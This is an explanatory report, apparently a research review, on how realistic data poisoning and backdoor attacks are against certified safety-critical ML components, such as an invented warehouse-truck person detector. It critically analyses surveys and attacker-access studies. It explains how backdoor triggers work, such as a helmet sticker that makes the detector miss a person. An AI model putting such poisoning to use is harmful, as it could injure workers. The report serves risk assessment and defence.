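# How realistic data poisoning is as a threat to industrial safety-critical machine learning

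## Training data in a certified component and how it can be wrong

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. The first known attack dates from 2006 and misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute (2025). Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers and language models. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies fear data poisoning more than any other attack on their models, but *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) found that published attacks often assume more access than industry gives. Manufacturers who put trained models into safety functions therefore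 have to decide how much to spend on guarding training data against an attack that may never happen.

A safety function keeps a machine from hurting someone. For example, a light barrier stops a press when a hand breaks the beam. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on the control or protection system working correctly. Engineers grade it in performance levels from a to e under ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, and in safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4 under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. A certified ML component is a trained model that is used in a safety function and that an assessor has accepted as meeting a safety standard or regulation.

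Few certified safety components use machine learning. *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), by the Czech company Invanta, announced that a camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a danger zone had been certified to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and called it the first of its kind in the world. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník reported that the certificate came from TÜV, a name that several German inspection companies share. One of them, TÜV SÜD, still says the number of established test procedures for AI-based systems is limited. Most published detail on how to build and assess these components comes from research demonstrators.

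### A warehouse truck

The example in this paragraph, including its numbers, is invented. A driverless truck carries pallets through aisles where people also walk, and it brakes when a person detector finds someone ahead in its camera images. To build the detector, the maker bought a pretrained backbone, a network that another company had already trained to extract visual features, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 200,000 images of its own. Two suppliers labelled these images by drawing boxes around the people in them, and one labeller at one of the suppliers handled 2,000 images. Before release, the model must pass a test on 20,000 images. The maker freezes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, at certification and retrains the model twice a year.

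A real truck of this kind would fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists it among the machinery standards, alongside ISO 13849-1.

### How data determine behaviour

The detector is a function f with a very large number of adjustable weights θ. Given n images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, training searches for the weights that make the average error small:

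(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The loss ℓ grows as the detector's output moves away from the label. Nobody writes down what a person looks like, so the labelled images, the initial weights and the training settings determine how the detector responds to a person.

One labeller's 2,000 images make up 1% of that sum, but their influence depends on what they show. If they show upright people in good light, tens of thousands of similar images outweigh any labelling mistakes. If they include most of the pictures of people crouching behind pallets, their labels largely determine what the truck does when someone crouches behind a pallet.

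A safety argument for the detector therefore has to address its data. With conventional software, an assessor can check the code against a specification. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues built a detector at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS to stop a robot arm when a worker comes near. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, they point out that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, for example of what defines a human, and conclude that "the training data represent the specification".

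*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns this into a procedure. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Developers who follow it state how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced their data must be. For the truck, relevance would mean pictures taken from the height of its camera, and completeness would mean every kind of lighting in the warehouse. The developers also keep separate datasets for training, for their own testing and for verification. The verification set stays hidden from them and is used only once they consider the model fit for release, because developers who know which images the model failed on can train it to get those images right without fixing the wider weakness that caused the failures. The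 truck's 20,000 test images serve as the verification set.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the full AMLAS method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system in a simulator and publishes the complete safety case. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though the team kept the operating conditions minimal. The team excluded attacks, following the automotive standard they worked to. The data checks that AMLAS recommends (experts review a random subset, several labellers agree on each sample, and the data come from diverse sources) are suited to catching honest mistakes. They might also catch a clumsy saboteur, but an image that looks relevant and has a correct label would pass all of them, regardless of who added it or why.

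A model can be wrong without causing an accident. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) stresses, as AMLAS does, that a safety argument for a model has meaning only within the wider system. Kurzidem and colleagues, for instance, mounted three cameras around their robot arm and added a conventional motion detector as a fallback.

They also relied on repeated detection over consecutive frames. On a deliberately hard test set of 2,520 frames, their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 marked persons, about a quarter. If the system misses a person only when the detector fails in nine consecutive frames, the chance falls to 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Their target, performance level b, allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, though the comparison is loose because the first figure is a probability per nine frames and the second is a rate per hour. The researchers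 stress that the calculation also holds only if the nine misses are statistically independent. A worker who bends down to tie a shoe is still bending down nine frames later, so the detector may miss them every time. Repetition therefore protects against random errors but not against systematic ones, which are the kind an attacker would want to cause.

### What poisoning does to a model

Accidental corruption is training data that is unintentionally wrong, missing or damaged, for example because a labeller overlooked a half-hidden person or a failing disk garbled a folder. Poisoning is deliberate corruption, and its several forms differ in what the attacker wants from the model.

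Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. The crudest method is label flipping, which Cinà and colleagues illustrate with a classifier of dogs and parrots. The attacker swaps the labels on some of the training pictures, which shifts the boundary between the two classes and raises errors across all new pictures. The attacker may have to poison a large share of the data. The attack also tends to be noticed because, as NIST notes, the damage usually shows in the performance figures that developers already monitor.

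Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. In feature collision, a technique that Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a parrot until the network's internal features for it match those of a particular photograph of a dog. The parrot picture still looks like a parrot and keeps its correct label, but a model fine-tuned on it classifies the dog in that photograph as a parrot. The attack fails if fine-tuning also updates the layers that extract the features, so the truck's exposure would depend on whether the maker leaves the purchased backbone unchanged. Targeting a single photograph also makes little sense when the camera moves. A version that NIST calls subpopulation poisoning fits a warehouse better because it targets every sample that shares some features, such as everyone in orange overalls.

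A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The best-known demonstration, from 2017, used traffic signs. The attackers put a small sticker on some training images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified stop signs correctly unless they carried the sticker. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation that also works for images. A function T adds the trigger to an input and a function L changes its label, so the attacker replaces some pairs (x, y) in the training set with (T(x), L(y)). If the backdoor succeeds, the trained model f still gives the right output f(x) for ordinary inputs, but f(T(x)) is whatever the attacker chose.

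On the truck, the labeller with 2,000 images could leave out the box around anyone whose helmet carries a certain sticker. If that sticker appears nowhere else in the 200,000 images, no correctly labelled example contradicts the omission, and the model can reduce its training error by learning the exception. A release test without stickers checks only whether f(x) is right, so it would not reveal this exception. Cinà and colleagues make the same point about outsourced training, where a dishonest trainer has to keep accuracy high to avoid raising suspicion during the customer's validation.

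"Clean-label" poisoning describes a limit on what the attacker can change, rather than a goal. NIST lists it among attacker capabilities as a "label limit", meaning that the attacker can alter training samples but not their labels. Fendley and colleagues define it by whether a human would judge the label of every altered sample correct. Availability, targeted and backdoor attacks all have clean-label versions. Someone who supplies pictures to the truck's maker, which then sends them out for labelling, works under this limit. The labeller can change the boxes but not the pixels, and so can use the helmet sticker as a trigger only if it already appears in the pictures.

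### What poisoning is not

Poisoning differs from accidental corruption only in intent. A labeller who misreads the instructions and never marks crouching people could produce exactly the same data set as one who leaves them out on purpose, and the truck would behave the same way. But an attacker can choose where the errors fall, how closely they cluster, and whether the release test is likely to cover them. Accidental errors can also cluster, as they do when a labeller misreads the instructions, but nobody has placed them to avoid the test.

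Altering inputs in operation is a different attack, called evasion. For example, a person who wears a printed pattern that confuses the detector has not changed the training data. Backdoor attacks usually involve both training data and operating inputs, because someone has to bring the planted trigger in front of the camera. NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both. This is slightly too strict, because Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks in which the inputs that set off the planted behaviour occur without the attacker's involvement. If the trigger were a common safety vest, the attacker would not need to be near the site.

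An attacker who can write to the server where the maker stores the released model can replace its weights without touching the training data. NIST calls control over a model's parameters "model poisoning". Fendley and colleagues criticize researchers for using "poisoning" alone for both this and the alteration of data, although the techniques and their implications differ. The purchased backbone's weights may carry a backdoor because someone altered the vendor's training images, which is data poisoning, or because someone edited the weights afterwards. Either way, the truck's maker receives a file of numbers. A cryptographic signature on that file would expose a substitution made after signing, but not a backdoor already trained in.

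### Stating the threat

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge (what the attacker can see) and capability (what the attacker can change). Grosse and colleagues use the same three parts. Security researchers grade knowledge from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works. Capability includes the poison budget, the number or share of training samples the attacker can change.

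The labeller's goal might be to make the truck fail to brake for people with the helmet sticker. Their knowledge would cover the labelling instructions and their own images, but neither the network nor the release test. Their capability would be to change the labels on 2,000 of the maker's 200,000 images (1%), and perhaps to put a sticker on a helmet in the warehouse. A dishonest backbone vendor could share the goal but have almost the opposite means, with full control over the starting weights and no access to the maker's images. A defence against one may therefore do nothing against the other. For example, double-checking a sample of labels makes the labeller's attack harder but has no effect on the vendor's.

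Even a complete threat model does not show that anyone will carry out the attack it describes. Grosse and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders both weigh costs against benefits. An attack happens only if the attacker gains more than it costs, and a defence makes sense only if it costs less than the damage it would prevent, weighted by how likely that damage is. A claim that poisoning threatens the truck could mean that the attack is possible, which an experiment with a realistic budget can show; that practitioners fear it, which a survey can show; or that someone has done it, which takes a documented incident to show. It could also mean that the maker should pay to prevent it. To decide that, the maker needs to know who would attack, what the attack would achieve, and what its existing checks against honest mistakes would catch. In which of these senses is data poisoning a realistic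 threat to a component like the truck's?

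## What practitioner surveys show about fear of poisoning

The claim that companies fear data poisoning more than any other attack comes from one question that Microsoft researchers asked 28 organisations. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models at each organisation and the person responsible for securing its infrastructure, sometimes the same person. The researchers went through a list of 11 attacks on machine learning and asked each organisation to pick the single attack that would affect it most.

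Ten respondents picked poisoning, six picked model stealing (copying a model by querying it), and four picked model inversion (recovering private training data from a model). "Backdoored ML" got four votes, membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) got three, and adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion) got two. Nobody picked the other five attacks, which included adversarial examples in the physical world and attacks on the machine-learning supply chain.

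These votes add up to 29, not 28. The paper's table of sectors also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have miscounted the organisations by one. One vote makes little difference, but the sample is small. If each of the 16 organisations that chose poisoning or model stealing had chosen between the two by coin toss, the split would have been at least as uneven as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time, so the interviews are weak evidence even of which attack organisations fear most.

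The wording of the options probably mattered too. The paper gives the 2017 stop-sign backdoor as its example of both "backdoored ML", which got four votes, and "attacking the ML supply chain", which got none. The backdoor and poisoning votes together come to 14 of 29, although a supplier can plant a backdoor without altering any data.

### Impact, not likelihood

The survey question was about how much an attack would hurt, not how likely it is. A factory owner could name fire as the event that would hurt the business most and still not expect one. Kumar and colleagues themselves describe the risk of an attack as depending on both its impact and its likelihood, and they suggest judging likelihood separately by having an independent security team attack the system.

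The rest of the interviews suggest that few organisations expected an attack soon. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" and named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threat. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and only five had working knowledge of such attacks, so most were choosing from a list of attacks they knew little about. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining why it worried about giving customers inappropriate recommendations.

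Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. The list of sectors includes no makers of machinery or vehicles. The researchers suggest that attacks in the physical world may have got no votes because the organisations they spoke to had no physical components "like cars or drones".

A cybersecurity firm has particular reason to worry about its training data because its malware detector learns from samples that criminals wrote. Cinà and colleagues point out that the labels may also come from an outside service such as VirusTotal. By contrast, the maker of the warehouse truck collects pictures of people in aisles, who are not trying to evade the detector.

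Kumar and colleagues also limited the interviews to failures caused by an attacker. This excluded accidents such as naturally corrupted inputs and distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the training data. A developer who worried mainly about careless labelling had no way to say so. The result therefore cannot show whether practitioners fear poisoning more than honest mistakes, which the truck's maker needs to know to divide a budget between them.

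### How the finding grew

Kumar and colleagues wrote only that data poisoning had caught the attention of enterprises. Cinà and colleagues, citing them, call data poisoning "the most feared threat faced today by companies that work with machine learning". This description substitutes fear for the damage an attack would do and generalises from 28 organisations to companies as a whole.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, say that their own larger survey confirms the finding. Two of them, Kathrin Grosse and Battista Biggio, also worked on the paper by Cinà and colleagues. The researchers described six attacks to 139 practitioners, without naming the attacks, and asked how relevant each was to their work. They invented one of the six, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model, to check whether people were reading carefully.

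| Position in the questionnaire | Attack described | Average relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering training data to harm performance (poisoning) | 2.37 |
| 2 | Altering inputs to cause wrong outputs (evasion) | 1.99 |
| 3 | Planting a backdoor through training data | 1.76 |
| 4 | Deleting the model through training data (invented) | 0.26 |
| 5 | Membership inference | 1.71 |
| 6 | Model stealing | 1.71 |

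Everyone saw the attacks in the same order, starting with poisoning, and leaving out the invented attack, the scores never rise from one question to the next. In an appendix, the researchers say they assume poisoning scored higher because respondents got tired, but they also suggest that Kumar and colleagues may have been right. The averages also count people who gave no rating, so questions skipped late in the form may have lowered the later scores. Tiredness cannot explain everything, because respondents gave the invented attack a low score and then scored the next two higher. But the survey cannot separate concern about poisoning from the effect of asking about it first, so "confirm" is too strong a word.

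The wording of the first question matters even more for a safety component. The question describes availability poisoning, while respondents rated backdoors separately and scored them lower. If the ranking is real, practitioners worry less about backdoors than about availability poisoning, which the truck's release test is more likely to catch.

### What practitioners had seen

Before describing any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents an open question about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. Few respondents named poisoning, which came up seven times, compared with three for evasion and one for model stealing. Ordinary security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system, came up 35 times. Worries about data came up 52 times, and some of these could include poisoning, because many people wrote little more than "data security".

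Of the survey's 139 respondents, 17.2% rated their risk of suffering an attack on their AI systems within a year as high or very high, and about half rated it low or very low. The question covered attacks of every kind, so the share who expected poisoning in particular was probably smaller.

Twenty-four respondents said that someone or something had already circumvented their AI systems, but only five described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave no usable detail.

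Three of those five incidents were cases of evasion. In two of them, image-recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. These two come closest to the warehouse truck example, but the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

The other two cases were poisoning. One respondent wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models.

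This second account deserves attention because the workers could do damage without knowing anything about neural networks. They already had access to the labels and a personal reason to misuse that access. The truck's labeller is in the same position. But the account is a single anonymous report that does not say what the models were for and does not separate working slowly from falsifying labels. It also describes general harm to the models, not a hidden failure designed to get through a release test.

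Another respondent described a badly configured filter whose effects looked like a poisoning attack. The filter made a single family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than its predecessor, which affected its deployment. The respondent's team found the cause, but a less careful team could have reported the error as an attack, or a real attack as a filter problem.

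### Why they called it relevant or irrelevant

Grosse and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings. Sixty-nine gave reasons why poisoning was relevant and 51 gave reasons why it was not. The most common reason for relevance, with ten mentions, was that the attack fitted the respondent's application. One of these respondents, who used AI for security, saw tampering with training data as a good way for attackers to evade the system. Impact on performance had nine mentions, and nine people said poisoning was relevant without giving an argument.

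The paper's table also lists nine mentions of "impact on safety" for poisoning. These are probably not direct evidence about safety-critical systems, because the researchers use "safety" for failures that nobody caused on purpose and "security" for failures caused by an attacker. For evasion, the same table lists six mentions of "impact on safety", and the text describes six people who thought the problem was not a security issue at all and might be, for example, overfitting (a model learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones). The researchers had a separate category for harm to people, which is not among the five most frequent reasons. The nine therefore probably saw poisoning as a kind of malfunction and were not thinking of someone getting hurt.

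Among those who called poisoning irrelevant, 14 said that outsiders had no access to their data. Nine said poisoning did not apply to their use case, including one whose data came from their organisation's own clinical studies. Eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them. Five relied on people checking the data, and another five had other defences.

The first of these arguments does not apply well to the truck's maker, because its labelling suppliers and backbone vendor are outsiders with access to parts of the training pipeline. Doubt about the attacker's motive applies better, since it is hard to say what anyone would gain by making one warehouse truck fail to detect a pedestrian. The surveys recorded such doubts but did not test them.

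### Knowledge and concern

The 40 respondents who reported knowing about attacks on machine learning worried more about them than the other 99 did. They gave poisoning an average score of 2.88, against 2.17 among the others, and also scored backdoors and the other real attacks higher. They had not experienced more circumventions, so more frequent attacks do not seem to explain their greater concern. Their estimates of their overall risk also did not differ significantly from the others'. Grosse and colleagues compare the relationship to the chicken and the egg, since learning about attacks may cause worry and worry may lead people to learn about attacks.

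The recruitment method may have raised the level of concern further. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and through online communities, one of them devoted to a toolbox for defending models against attacks. Some people declined to take part because they felt the topic was not relevant to their area. The 15 respondents from IT security companies also rated backdoors and evasion as significantly more relevant than the other respondents did, and rated poisoning somewhat higher. This is another reason for caution with the interviews by Kumar and colleagues, where cybersecurity firms were the largest group.

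*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller survey of 12 professionals. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. However, the researchers ran six statistical tests, and neither security result would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Of the eight respondents who had worked with neural networks, five picked poisoning as the attack that best described what someone could do to one, which is a judgement about what is possible. The researchers recruited some of the respondents at a 2023 conference, so the survey provides little evidence of how opinion has changed since then.

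Earlier interview studies suggest that many practitioners know too little to be worried. Boenisch and colleagues (2021) found low awareness of security among practitioners overall, according to Grosse and colleagues. Kakkad and colleagues report that Bieringer and colleagues found that some interviewees took attacks on machine learning seriously while others were unaware of them or unconcerned, and that many interviewees confused these attacks with ordinary security problems. Mink and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people, concluded that a main obstacle to awareness was a lack of exposure to such attacks and to the tools for studying them. Low concern in a survey may therefore mean that people have considered the threat and dismissed it, or that they have never thought about it.

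### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In the most dramatic recent survey result, 26% of 3,000 IT security leaders in Britain and the United States said their organisations had suffered data poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says people had previously thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread. The polling company Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells a data privacy and compliance platform, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025).

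In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, two of 139 people (1.4%) described a poisoning incident, compared with 26% in the other survey. This eighteenfold difference probably has a lot to do with how the two surveys counted incidents. Grosse and colleagues read each description and found that 19 of 24 reported circumventions were something else or too vague to classify. The 26% is based on what respondents believed had happened to their organisations, so it cannot be used as a rate of confirmed attacks, least of all for safety components. Attacks may also have become more common between the surveys, and security leaders may see more of them than individual engineers do.

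Poisoning appears less prominent when a survey also covers other concerns about AI. For *The Attack Surface*, the cybersecurity vendor Darktrace asked respondents about their concerns with the use of AI in their computing environments. Exposure of sensitive data came first, at 61%. "Model integrity risks", which combines poisoning with adversarial attacks, came sixth of eight, at 34%. Kumar and colleagues had offered only attacks on machine learning as options, so their survey could not compare poisoning with concerns such as data exposure. Neither survey listed wrong labels as an option.

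No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank poisoning among the concerns of companies that make cars, machinery, trains, aircraft or process plants. The closest by sector is Cisco's 2026 survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers in manufacturing, utilities and transportation. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* reports that cybersecurity was the largest obstacle to adopting AI in that survey, with 40% calling it a top barrier. But that figure covers cybersecurity as a whole, and the article links its rise to the growing number of connected machines and systems, which would be a problem even without poisoning.

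*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) comes closer to covering the developers of safety functions. It is based on interviews with 16 practitioners, nine of them from automotive and other safety-critical AI. The sample was deliberately weighted this way because autonomous driving makes heavy demands on data. However, the interviews were about data quality and did not compare attacks, so it remains largely unknown how developers of safety functions view poisoning relative to other threats.

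Security specialists who set priorities for the whole field have not put training data near the top either. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to score 68 possible projects by importance, then combined these scores with estimates of effort and existing work to calculate cost-effectiveness. The integrity of training data is not among the 18 priority areas they selected. The nearest is probably confidential computing, ranked fourth by importance, which would use special hardware to protect a model's weights, code and data while they are in use but would not detect a wrong label added earlier.

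The agenda mentions poisoning as a danger to valuable AI systems, but it describes defence against poisoning as part of the field's early work, when models were narrow components doing bounded tasks such as image recognition. The person detector in the truck is such a component. Gekker and colleagues were concerned mainly with the most capable general-purpose systems, so their ranking shows where attention has moved but is not evidence that the older problem has gone away. They published scores for only the highest-ranked projects, so it is unclear whether the experts scored training data low or never had it on their list.

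### Fear ahead of the evidence

Practitioners who fear poisoning could still be right. Few certified components contain trained models, so attackers have had few opportunities to poison one, and a short record of incidents is to be expected even if the threat is serious. Companies also cannot report backdoors in a survey if they never discover them. The people who know these attacks best may rate the threat higher because they understand something their colleagues do not. Safety engineers guard against hazards before anyone is hurt, for example by fitting a light barrier to a press.

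The comparison with the press is only partly fair, because the engineer knows that workers put their hands near the press every day and what happens if it closes. With the truck, nobody has shown that anyone has both the motive and the ability to alter the images. Saying that an attack leaves no trace is also a poor explanation for the lack of reports, because there would be no reports if nobody had ever tried one. Some respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues expressed high concern even about the attack that the researchers had made up.

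Expert concern is a good reason to look into poisoning, but the truck's maker cannot use it to decide how much to spend. Most of the experts in these surveys know computer security or machine learning, which helps them judge what an attack could do to a model more than who would want to attack a warehouse truck. The most common reason given for dismissing poisoning is that outsiders cannot get at the data. That is easier to check, and the same research group later asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders have.

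## How much training data attackers can reach, in research and in industry

Critics of poisoning research argue that published attacks alter a larger share of the training data than companies that train models for industry let outsiders alter. If so, the published results describe a risk that industry mostly does not face. Grosse and colleagues tested this argument in 2023 by comparing published attacks with answers from 271 people who work with AI. In one company they give as an example, an attacker can reach 1% of the training data, and they write that most academic attacks need more than that. The labeller in the warehouse truck example also reaches 1%.

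### How much data published attacks alter

Grosse and colleagues took their information on published attacks from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers with a focus on computer vision. It groups attacks by whether they alter up to 10%, up to 30%, or more than 30% of the training set. The table below shows the number of attacks in each group next to the survey answers, and converts the percentages into numbers of images for the truck.

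| Share of training data | Availability poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Respondents with this share of public data | Images in the truck example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% | more than 60,000 |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% | 20,000–60,000 |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% | fewer than 20,000 |
| None | – | – | 30.3% | 0 |

Two of the survey figures are upper limits because the questionnaire's answer options did not match the ranges used for the papers. Another 20.7% of respondents did not answer. Grosse and colleagues count 16 availability papers in their text, not 17. The extra paper, which has a small budget, seems to come from outside the review. Ten of the 32 "backdoor" papers use no trigger and aim at a few chosen inputs, so they are about targeted poisoning.

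An attacker who needs 10–30% of the truck's data would have to alter ten to thirty times as many images as the labeller handled. But the counts measure how much data researchers altered, which may be far more than their attacks needed. Altering another thousand images takes a researcher almost no effort, and an attack that succeeded at 20% might also have worked at 2%. Grosse and colleagues themselves mention attacks on image recognition that alter less than 3% of the data.

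In some backdoor papers, the victim outsources the whole training job to the attacker, who can alter as much data as they like because the victim never learns which data they used. Cinà and colleagues place at least ten attacks in this setting, including the 2017 stop-sign backdoor. In the truck example, the backbone vendor would have this control and could poison 30% of the backbone's training data as easily as 1%.

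The objection to large budgets is stronger against availability poisoning. In all but one of the papers in the table, the attacker alters at least 10% of the data. The availability attacks in the review also all target models trained from scratch, whereas the truck's maker fine-tunes a model it bought.

### What developers say about access

Of the 271 respondents, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% (about 18 people) said it was publicly accessible. Most of the others probably skipped the question, since a quarter of the sample left at least one of the four access questions blank. Most backdoor attacks also need access to the model's inputs in operation. Only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the training data and these inputs, which Grosse and colleagues call a low attack surface.

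The 4.7% figure suits models that run on a company's server and answer queries. The truck's model gets its input from a camera, so anyone who walks down the aisle can change that input, for example by wearing a sticker on their helmet. The 6.6% who exposed their training data are therefore the better comparison for machines with cameras.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because access can mean reading data or changing them. A user who marks emails as spam, for example, can change a filter's training data without seeing the rest. The 6.6% may also include companies whose data anyone can download but no outsider can change.

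The real cases of poisoning that Cinà and colleagues list suggest that open access attracts attackers. All of them involve systems that learned from whatever the public sent, so the attackers didn't have to break into anything. The cases include Tay, similar chatbots in Chinese and Korean, and a search engine's auto-complete feature. In another, extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to get them into Google's image search. The truck's maker collects its own images and gives the public no way to add to them.

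### Public sources and purchased models

A company that restricts access to its training data may still have collected them from the internet. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 7.4% took between half and three-quarters of their data from public sources, and another 10% took more than three-quarters. An attacker could alter public data before the company collects them.

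These percentages probably leave out some of the respondents with closed data. If they covered the whole group, 47.1% would be 91 people, but only about 82 people in the whole sample said they used no public data. The figures fit a group of about 121. This possible mistake does not change the point that closed data sets can have open origins.

The share of training data that is public usually overstates how much an attacker could change, because nobody controls all the public pictures in a large data set. For instance, Grosse and colleagues calculate that an attack which alters 5% of the training data could affect 40.6% of respondents, because at least 5% of their data is public. If exactly 5% of a company's data is public, the attacker would have to alter every public sample. Grosse and colleagues also do not know what quality checks companies run on public data.

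Both sides of the comparison are therefore probably too high. An attacker needs to control less of the training data than the papers suggest, and an outsider can control less of it than the share that is public. The gap between research and industry could be wider or narrower than the table shows.

Respondents who knew more about AI, and companies with more mature AI projects, tended to use less public data, though the correlations were weak (about −0.24). Security knowledge made no significant difference to how open the data or models were. The maker of a certified component probably has relatively mature AI projects, so it may be less exposed through public data than the average company in the survey.

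Purchased models are a bigger problem for the critics' argument. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Like the 48.1%, the truck's maker fine-tunes a purchased model, and its access controls don't protect against a backdoor already in that model.

Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers deal with fine-tuning, but even these may not cover a poisoned backbone. Cinà and colleagues define this setting as one where the attacker alters the fine-tuning data, which for the truck means the maker's own images.

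Attackers can also interfere with training through software libraries, and 88.8% of the respondents used open-source code to develop their models. Grosse and colleagues cite attacks in which a manipulated library changes the order of the training data or the model's starting weights. They call these attacks complex because the attacker first has to get the altered library onto the victim's machine.

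### Whom the survey missed

The questionnaire distinguished access within a company (by employees and clients) from access by third parties, and the published figures describe only the latter. A manufacturer might well answer that third parties have no access to its training data even though a supplier's staff label its images every day. The 71.6% figure therefore does not show how many companies are safe from their own labellers, employees and suppliers.

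Only 9.2% of respondents, about 25 people, worked for car makers or their suppliers, and the paper has no separate category for machinery, rail or process plants. Cybersecurity (13.7%) and healthcare (15.5%) were both larger. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the industry but do not break down their access results that way. A figure for the automotive group would have been of little use anyway, because even a random sample of 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

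The researchers give a margin of error of about 6% for the whole sample. This assumes random sampling, but they recruited people through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They found a similar mix of age, gender and education in earlier surveys of AI practitioners, which is some reassurance, but this doesn't show how representative the answers on data access are.

The researchers also asked how easily people could assess the quality of their training data and how detectable attacks would be, which would have helped show whether a company would notice an attack. They judged the answers uninformative and left them out because the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, were spread so evenly around 50.

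### Poisoning with a realistic budget

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) took the critique further by testing attacks with budgets the researchers considered realistic. They studied federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to some participants. Each trains it on local data and returns the change in the weights, and the server combines these changes, usually by averaging. Google uses this method for next-word prediction in its keyboard app, Gboard, and two of the four researchers worked at Google.

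Earlier researchers assumed that attackers could control up to 25% of participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that this would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% for attackers who alter the data on a device and 0.01% for attackers who break into the device and falsify the weight changes directly. They based these limits on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not on a count of compromised phones.

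The researchers then simulated attacks on three data sets. When they mislabelled data on 0.1% of the devices, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters, from 86.6% to 85.1% on small photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. Falsifying the weight changes on 0.01% of the devices did more damage, reducing accuracy on handwritten characters to 73.4%. These handwriting figures conflict with the paper's results section, which gives losses of about 5 points for mislabelled data and 2 points for falsified weight changes. Simple defences, such as limiting the size of each weight change, kept the losses to about one point or less when the same shares of devices were attacked.

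Much of this robustness comes from the server using only a small sample of devices in each round of training. In the handwriting test, it picked 50 out of 34,000. If an attacker controls 0.1% of the devices, about 95% of rounds include none of the attacker's devices (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). The truck's detector lacks this protection because its maker trains on one central data set, so every pass through the data includes the labeller's 2,000 images.

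Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only availability poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. They note in an appendix that simple label flipping has little effect on that accuracy but can plant a backdoor in a federated model despite state-of-the-art defences. A manufacturer would be wrong to conclude from their results that small poisoning budgets are also harmless in backdoor attacks, which a release test is least likely to catch.

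The researchers' second setting is closer to industry. Up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together, and each gathers data from many users. Mislabelled data from a small share of those users had no effect, even when the server simply averaged the weight changes. The researchers did not test an attacker who breaks into one of the organisations and falsifies its weight changes, which they argue is unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They also assumed that the organisations did not inspect their users' data, and left clean-label attacks, which are designed to survive inspection, to future work.

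### What the attacker has to know

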